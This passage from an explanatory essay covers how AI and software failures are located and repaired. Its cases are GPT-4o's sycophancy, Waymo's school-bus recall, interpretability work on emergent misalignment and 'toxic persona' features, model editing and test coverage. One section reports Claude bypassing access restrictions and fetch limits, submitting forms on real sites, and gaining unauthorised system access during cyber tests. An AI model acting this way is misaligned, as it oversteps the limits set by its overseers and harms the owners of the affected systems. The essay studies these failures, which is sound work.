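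OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But it does not set a threshold between warmth and flattery, so a tester could not have checked an answer against it the way a programmer checks a date against the calendar. The updated model behaved as its training had rewarded, which makes the flaw closer to a functional insufficiency than to a malfunction.

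Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". The comparison holds for when the fault began, because OpenAI could name the update that introduced the behaviour. It holds less well for where the fault lay, because OpenAI traced it to a bundle of training changes, not to any part of the finished network. OpenAI could restore an older copy without investigating further.

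The rollback removed everything the update had added, including its intended improvements, whereas the fix to binary search changed nothing that had worked. The restored version may still have been sycophantic, since OpenAI said only that its responses were more balanced. The company has since committed to testing for sycophancy before each launch and to treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, though it accepts that its tests will not catch everything.

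### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm extended, since children may be crossing the road. On 17 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis in response to media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

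Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which manufacturers notify the regulator of a defect. It involved two parts of the driving software:

1. Waymo's cars had long had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September.
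3. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The older features then moved the car on, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

This resembles Reason's account of accidents quite closely. The older features were a latent condition that caused no known trouble of this kind until a later decision, sensible in itself, combined with them. Even so, Waymo's engineers identified the interaction in October. Their hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, along with other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, knew of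 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, and reported no collisions.

Waymo did not state in the recall report whether the prediction method and the older features used learned models or ordinary code. A programmer could write a priority between two manoeuvres as a rule, so this may be a conventional software defect in a product that also contains neural networks. The fact that the car drives itself is not enough reason to count the failure as evidence about networks.

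When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its software fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A week later, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials said Waymo vehicles had illegally passed school buses at least three more times since the update.

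The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes a later case in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop, and there was no crash.

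The car in that incident had stopped correctly and stayed stopped until a person gave it a wrong answer. That answer was an active failure in Reason's sense, and it looks quite different from the interaction Waymo had repaired. One could also blame whoever designed a system that let a single wrong answer send the car past the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look into what caused these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations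 since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The fix did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas almost a year had passed between the fix and the query. If there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the ten months after it, 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 1.5. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with the real figures, because NHTSA keeps the total confidential. A fair comparison would also need the distance the cars had driven.

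The public counts do not settle it either. Reuters gives 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and six by schools in Atlanta. Education Week (2026) had already reported nine in Atlanta since May 2025. The interaction that Waymo repaired cannot have caused any of those nine that happened before the August release. Waymo's engineers found that interaction while analysing "increased rates" of such events, which suggests that a few had been happening before the increase.

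Passing a stopped school bus is a failure that several faults can produce. Waymo may have completely removed the fault described in its recall, while its cars continued to pass buses for other reasons. NHTSA's query could also show that the repair was incomplete.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic reported on things that Claude had done during tests and inside the company that nobody had intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

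- exploiting a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have done so;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

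The contexts shared some features. In each category, Claude had tools that could act on real systems and was technically able to take a course of action it should not have taken. In at least two of the categories, Claude got around an explicit limit, much as some models in Lim and Neo's audits used a colleague's password when their own failed.

These categories describe actions rather than causes, so the number of categories does not tell us the number of flaws. A single general tendency to press on past obstacles could produce all four kinds of action, or one category could contain cases with different causes. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and limited the detail it gave about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

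*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents one kind of harm but does not make the model less inclined to get around a restriction. It also does not cover the other setting in the report, the company's own everyday use of Claude. After two months, it is too early to judge how well the measure has worked.

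Anthropic has explained more about four graver incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet.

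The misconfiguration is a discrete defect, and without it Claude could not have reached those systems. But it does not explain everything Claude did once it was connected. Anthropic also edited one transcript so that it gave stronger signs of a real environment. Claude Mythos 5 then showed more awareness that it might do real harm, but it still took offensive actions. A mistaken belief about being in a simulation was therefore not the whole cause in this case. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

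Finding the incidents was also difficult. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and the agent found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed, although Claude had internet access in those too. Anthropic noticed this set only while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The October cases were less severe, and Anthropic wrote of those it had identified "to date", so there may be more.

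### How the choice of incidents affects the comparison

| Incident | One cause? | Located? | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's poor answers | No, three bugs | Yes, in the software around the network | Yes, by Anthropic's account |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Probably several changes together | To one update, but not to a part of the network | The rollback removed the update and its improvements |
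| Waymo and school buses | One interaction for the recall, but at least one later case looks different | Yes, for the recall | Violations continued, and NHTSA is investigating why |
| Claude's unintended actions | Not established | Anthropic classified the actions by what Claude did | Too early to judge |

In both chatbot incidents, users saw a familiar model behaving worse. Engineers could fix one by repairing the software around the network, without changing the parameters, but the other required the company to replace the parameters. Users therefore cannot tell from a chatbot's answers alone which kind of fault has made it worse. They cannot tell from the remedy either, because both companies used rollbacks, and Anthropic used them for two of its three bugs.

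Four incidents cannot show how often failures have a discrete cause. Anthropic's three bugs are useful here because they contrast with the other incidents, so they give no basis for estimating what share of incidents come from ordinary defects. The other three incidents also differ too much in technology and stakes to represent a larger group.

Failures are more likely to be published when somebody can explain them. A company that has found and fixed a bug has more to report than one whose model has deteriorated for no reason it can identify. It also has more reason to publish if customers suspect it of something worse, as Anthropic's denial about server load suggests some did. The same bias affects the programming questions in Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy, because each had to have an accepted answer.

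Regulation is also likely to make a problem look discrete, because the recall form asks a manufacturer to describe a defect, the affected versions and a remedy. No recall form covered the wider pattern of cars passing buses, which is recorded instead in school districts' tallies and in a query that is still open.

Failures are also more likely to be investigated when they are easy to notice. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT when it began to flatter them. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice to a small group of patients might never be investigated. Failures that are rare, scattered and hard to recognise are the most likely to be missing from any collection of incident reports, and they also seem the least likely to have a discrete cause.

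The companies responsible wrote most of these accounts and decided when to stop investigating. OpenAI stopped once it had traced the failure to a group of training changes, because it could restore an older model without knowing more. Waymo stopped once it had found an interaction between two features that a hotfix could address. Investigators often report the cause they were able to act on, and a deeper search might have shown that it was really several causes or the result of an earlier decision.

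## Can a flaw be located inside a network and removed?

OpenAI ended ChatGPT's flattery by restoring an older set of parameters, so nobody had to find out where in the new set the flattery came from. A repair like Bloch's would require engineers to find the part of the network that produces the bad behaviour and change it without affecting anything else the network does. Researchers have become better at finding such parts, but they often can't remove what they find, and many successful repairs don't require finding anything.

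### Why one neuron seldom means one thing

A neuron is one of the numbers that a network calculates at an intermediate stage. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a neuron in a language model typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions, rather than standing for one concept. Part of the reason is probably superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

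Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three features: Paris, tennis and sarcasm. The most even arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart.

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sarcasm | −0.5 | −0.87 |

An engineer could try to remove sarcasm by switching off neuron 2, which responds strongly to it. But tennis and sarcasm would then both produce the pattern (−0.5, 0), so the rest of the network could not distinguish them. A more careful engineer would instead subtract the part of each pattern that lies along the sarcasm direction. This removes sarcasm completely, but it also lowers the readings for Paris and tennis from 1 to 0.75. In a real network, features overlap much less, but there are far more of them.

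To find the directions in the first place, researchers often train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the list of intermediate numbers h as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_k z_k\, d_k$$

Here d_k is the direction of feature k, and z_k is how active it is. On any given text, z_k is zero for nearly all features. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label such as "sarcasm". The label is a guess, so they test it by steering, which means adding a multiple of d_k to the model's intermediate numbers while it runs. They then check whether the model's answers change as they would expect from the label.

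### A familiar name and an invented answer

Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, with a dictionary of 30 million features, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. For a given prompt, they drew a diagram of which features influenced which others. They then strengthened or weakened some of those features in the model itself to check the diagram.

One diagram helps explain why the model sometimes invents answers. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question. For Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar people and topics suppressed this group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated these "known entity" features for Batkin, the model named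 a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

The same features were involved in a mistake that the researchers had not induced. The model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-entity features were active, though less so than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

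In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this locates an error but not yet a fault. The model seems to have used a name's familiarity as a signal that it could answer, and that signal is usually reliable. Removing it would not repair the model, which needs the signal for questions it can answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the signal in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". A better repair would make the signal depend on the question as well as the name, but the diagram does not show which parameters to change.

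The tool gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones. The diagrams describe a simplified replacement for the model, not the model itself. Steering had to be very strong to produce interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

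### Emergent misalignment

A more general flaw has proved easier to trace. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not occur when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or insecure code requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone therefore does not explain the change.

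Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model that they had trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o:

1. They ran the model before and after the bad training on 44 test questions and recorded the activity of 2.1 million features.
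2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original model towards each of these in turn, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making the model incoherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models away from each of the ten, which reduced the misalignment.

The most powerful of the ten was active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others concerned sarcasm. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad car advice then strengthens a malicious character, because doing so makes that advice more probable and lowers the loss, but the character also gives bad answers on other subjects.

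This is good evidence that a broad change in behaviour can have a compact cause. Monitoring the toxic persona feature could also let developers detect the problem before it shows up in ordinary testing. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the test questions. Misalignment appeared only once the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

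But this search was easier than most would be. Wang and colleagues knew which behaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model with a copy from just before its short fine-tuning. When they ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. Someone would still have had to recognise it as the important one, and Wang and colleagues do not know how well researchers could establish what such features cause without already knowing the bad behaviour.

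Wang and colleagues reduced the model's misalignment without using the features. They trained the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Some other bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels even after longer training.

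Later findings differ on how robust emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and in most cases developers could avoid it by stopping the fine-tuning earlier. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. Once the researchers had corrected for length, further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. This is a reason to check whether a quick repair survives further training, though it does not show that Wang and colleagues' repair had the same weakness.

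### Blocking the features during training

If ten or twenty features control a flaw, developers could try to stop training from strengthening them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They identified 20 features in much the same way as Wang and colleagues, then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice with an added penalty. For the features that misalignment strengthens, the total loss was

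$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\!\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

with a mirror-image term for features that misalignment weakens. The penalty is zero unless a feature becomes more active than it was in the original model. The aim was demanding, because the model still had to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming malicious in general.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. A more moderate penalty, applied to six kinds of bad training data, reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while the share of incoherent answers rose by less than 3 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. The same 20 features worked for all six, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu had found them using only financial advice. Penalising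 randomly chosen features did not have this effect.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then continued the training, and the misalignment gradually came back. It returned even when they kept the later layers of the network fixed, so it did not depend on those layers learning to work around the block. It disappeared when they replaced the intermediate numbers at the blocked layer with those of the original model, so the cause was at that layer or before it. They searched there again and found other features that could produce the same behaviour. When they blocked both sets, misalignment stayed lower.

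The 20 features therefore seem to have been only one of several ways the model could produce the bad behaviour. The test was severe in one respect, because the training data kept rewarding bad advice, which doesn't happen to a finished model whose parameters stay fixed. But developers do train their models further, and an inspector who checked only the original 20 features would have missed the flaw's return.

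### One weight that a model cannot do without

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found what looks like an extreme case of localisation. Llama-7B, an open language model, has about seven billion parameters, and setting one particular parameter to zero ruins it. The table below gives the model's average accuracy on standard tests and its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

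| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| The 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |

For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. The weight produces one exceptionally large intermediate number early in the network, which persists through all later layers. Restoring that number by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. Other models had between one and six super weights, and Yu and colleagues published the weights' positions.

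If a memory fault in a chip changed the super weight, that would be a discrete defect, and an engineer could repair it by restoring the old value. But the super weight does not store any particular ability. Removing it disables the network much as pulling out a fuse turns off every lamp in a house.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the published positions. In five other models they chose weights by size alone, and removing those had no measurable effect. They also tried to improve a model by training only its most important weights. Training 4,096 of the supposed super weights and keeping everything else fixed lowered the score of a small model, OLMo-1B, on a four-choice science test from 60.65% to 26.3%, about the same as guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights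 in the same layers instead raised the score to 64.18%. The weights whose removal does the most damage were therefore a poor place to make a correction.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

A wrong fact is about the simplest flaw a language model can have, so it is a good test of whether finding a flaw helps repair it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, could complete correctly.

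They located each fact by a method called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. If researchers add noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then run the noisy prompt again but copy the original intermediate numbers back into a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

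$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. Researchers take a high value as a sign that those layers hold information about the fact.

Next, Hase and colleagues edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes one block of weights in a chosen layer so that the model gives a new answer. Contrary to what one would expect, edits were generally no more successful in the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result increased this to 94.8%.

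The result held for other editing methods, models and datasets. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the task, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In one variant, designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing did predict editing success to some extent, but ignoring it and editing an early or middle layer still worked better.

Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong about where facts are. One possible explanation is that an edit overrides a fact without removing it, and so can work at a layer other than the one where the fact is stored. The old answer might then still appear in response to an untested prompt. The finding also concerns individual facts and whole layers, whereas Ustaomeroglu and Qu worked with features and got better results when they chose the right ones. Locating a flaw can therefore be useful, but developers cannot assume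 that the place where it shows up is the best place to correct it.

### Side effects on neighbouring facts

An edit should change one fact and its paraphrases and leave similar facts alone. Hase and colleagues measure this with a neighbourhood score. Suppose that an editor makes the model answer that Paris is in Italy (research edits usually insert falsehoods, so that success is easy to recognise). The score checks what happens to Marseille:

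$$1 - \frac{|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}|}{0.5 + |p_{\text{before}} - 0.5|}$$

Here p is the probability that the model puts Marseille in Italy. If p rises from 0.02 to 0.30, the score is 1 − 0.28/0.98, or about 0.71. The denominator is the largest possible change, and a score of 1 would mean no side effect.

We would expect such side effects from superposition. Subramanian and colleagues cite research on groups of neurons that encode a type of relation, such as that between a country and its capital. The knowledge was spread over many neurons, different relations shared some of them, and switching off the neurons for one relation could affect others.

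A neighbourhood score covers only the neighbours that somebody thought to test. It also leaves out facts that should change because of the edit. For example, a model edited to place Paris in Italy should presumably also place the Louvre there.

### Updates that fix some answers and break others

Most repairs to deployed models are whole new versions rather than edits. Developers can measure the side effects by giving both versions the same test and comparing their answers one by one. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip, a term from Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*. The negative flip rate is the share of such cases among all N test inputs:

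$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\#\{i : \text{old right on } i,\ \text{new wrong on } i\}}{N}$$

Here is an invented update to a photo app, tested on 1,000 photographs:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 745 | 35 | 780 |
| Old version wrong | 55 | 165 | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The update corrects 55 mistakes and introduces 35 new ones, so accuracy rises from 78% to 80%, with a negative flip rate of 3.5%. The product is worse for a user whose photographs are among the 35, and for a company that built other software around the old version's answers. By comparison, Bloch's repair to binary search caused no negative flips.

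Real updates can also introduce new errors. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the image recogniser ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were right on 78.3% of test photographs, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If the gains and losses were equal, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the photographs without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, with ResNet-152 introduced new errors on 3%.

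Developers can reduce the rate by training the new version to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues added this penalty to the usual loss:

$$\sum_i \big(\alpha + \beta\, c_i\big)\, D_i$$

D_i measures how far the two versions' outputs differ on training example i, and c_i is 1 if the old version was right on that example and 0 otherwise. The constants α and β set how strongly the new version has to imitate the old one in general and on the examples the old one got right. For a smaller network trained twice on the same data, the penalty reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving more weight to examples the old version had got right reduced negative flips only to 5.72%. Averaging the answers of many networks reduced them to 1.70%, but with about 15 times as many parameters.

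Developers can always get the rate of negative flips to zero by keeping the old model, flaws included. Any change that corrects mistakes seems to carry some risk of new ones, which an average score does not reveal. The idea now extends beyond image recognition. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers also use negative flips to measure what language models lose when developers update them or train them to suit people's preferences. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a less visible kind, in which the new version still gets an input right but is easier to fool with a small change to it.

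### Repairing failures that have a name

Developers can accept some side effects from a repair that greatly reduces a serious failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents can produce such repairs. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, invented claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests. All ten already had public benchmarks (standard tests with an agreed way of scoring).

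For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. The score used three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

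$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving on a single test. Methods that significantly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions were rejected.

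The agents succeeded on all ten failures, and each time the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the automated audits. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

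These repairs reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. Nearly all the methods trained the model further, mostly on its own answers, which did not require first finding where in the network the failure came from. The main exception was disguised harmful requests, where methods also edited an internal direction that controls refusal.

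The check on general ability compared average scores, so a method could pass it despite causing many negative flips if it corrected about as many answers as it broke. Chen and colleagues accept that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure. Repairing one failure can also make another worse, so they had Claude Sonnet 5 repair all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the repaired version scored 65% in the audits, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

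All of this depends on somebody having already identified the failure. The agents also needed several independent tests of the same behaviour, each with a reliable way of scoring answers, because their methods did not generalise when they had only one benchmark. OpenAI, for example, had identified sycophancy as a problem before the GPT-4o update but had no launch test for it. The unseen benchmarks and the audits tested for the same ten failures, so they show that a repair can extend to new examples of a known failure, but not that it prevents unknown ones.

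Chen and colleagues write that when a new or rare failure has no benchmark, the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of models will have, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full test. People would still have to judge whether the test measures the right thing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks where such judgements are difficult, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

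### What a public register can record

A tool that builds tests from examples needs a supply of them, and users and outside researchers find many that developers miss. Conventional software has public registers for collecting them. An entry typically names a product, the affected versions and the version that contains the fix, a format that would easily fit Bloch's bug.

In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, published an entry on neural networks that classify inputs. It covers any such network trained by gradient descent, the usual method. An attacker who can influence the network's inputs can make it misclassify them, as with adversarial examples. CERT/CC calls this a "vulnerability in the algorithm" and gives examples from speech and face recognition, as well as a Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on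 the road.

Much of the standard form did not apply. CERT/CC listed no vendors because the entry did not describe a specific product. The severity score is 0, apparently because the harm depends on what each network is for, so nobody could fill in the fields used to calculate it. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but does not rule them out, and gave the usual advice to surround the software with other defences. The entry is a useful warning about a whole technology, but no developer could resolve it by releasing a new version.

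In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Building on a 2025 paper on flaw disclosure by Longpre and others, they define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows somebody or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The flaw need not be a faulty part, so the Longpre definition covers a translation model that is fine for film subtitles but unsuitable for a school. Under this definition, two organisations with different policies could disagree about whether the same behaviour is a flaw.

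The existing forms differed widely, with 7 fields in one and 53 in another. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (for example through a website or another company's product) and where the user was. Most forms asked only for the model's name. The name may be enough to identify a program, but a chatbot's behaviour also depends on its system prompt and the software around it, as Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs showed.

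Some flaws affect many companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Their form, FLARE-AI, can send one report to several developers and registers. It accepts reports of incidents that caused harm and of flaws that have not yet done so. It has only six required fields, so that people are more likely to complete it.

A good report can record a behaviour, the conditions in which it occurred and the steps to reproduce it. For a language model, it should also record how many attempts produced the behaviour, because the same prompt can give different answers. Recording a repair is harder. A developer could record that the behaviour's measured rate fell from 20% to 1% in a certain version, but would have to repeat the test after every later update, which might bring the behaviour back.

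## Can test coverage be defined for a neural network?

A developer who repeats the same tests after every update also needs to know how much those tests leave out. For ordinary programs, engineers judge this partly by coverage, the share of items on a list, usually pieces of code, that the tests have exercised at least once. A neural network contains little code, so researchers have tried lists of neurons, situations and written requirements instead.

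### What coverage measures in ordinary code

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run in at least one test. Testers use it mainly to find code their tests have missed. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program with a bug that appears only when the input is one particular 32-bit number. Random testing would need about four billion attempts on average to trigger the bug, but a coverage report would show after the first test that part of the program had never run.

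Branch coverage is stricter than statement coverage. Suppose a program prints a warning if a list is empty and then carries on. A single test with an empty list runs every statement, but full branch coverage also requires a test with a non-empty list.

For the most critical aircraft software, the usual measure is modified condition/decision coverage, which NASA developed. Testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4":

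| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes and make every condition true once and false once. But they differ in all three conditions, so comparing them can't show which one changed the outcome. For each condition, another pair of tests differs only in that condition and has different outcomes: tests 2 and 3 for the first, tests 3 and 4 for the second, and tests 1 and 4 for the third. Four tests are therefore enough, while testing every combination would take eight. With ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

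Even full coverage does not show that a program is correct. A few searches in a list of ten entries would run every statement of Bloch's binary search, including the faulty line, and every search would succeed. Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. Tests can run every line of a calendar program without revealing that it lacks the rule for century years.

### Why one picture runs all the code

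Pei and colleagues measured code coverage for 15 networks that recognised digits or photographs, steered cars or detected malicious software. One randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code for most of the networks, and ten inputs did so for all 15.

A neural network's code has almost no branches. It multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, layer after layer, whatever the picture shows. Pictures of a cat and a lorry produce different numbers but run the same lines of code. The network stores what it has learned in its parameters, but in a typical image recogniser nearly every parameter takes part in the calculation for every picture, so a list of parameters would be no more useful to testers than a list of statements.

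### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t for at least one test input. With N as the set of neurons and T as the set of test inputs, neuron coverage is

$$\text{NC}(T,t)=\frac{\#\{n\in N:\ \text{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{ for at least one } x\in T\}}{\#N}$$

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each layer. Here are invented outputs for a network with six neurons:

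| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Picture B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

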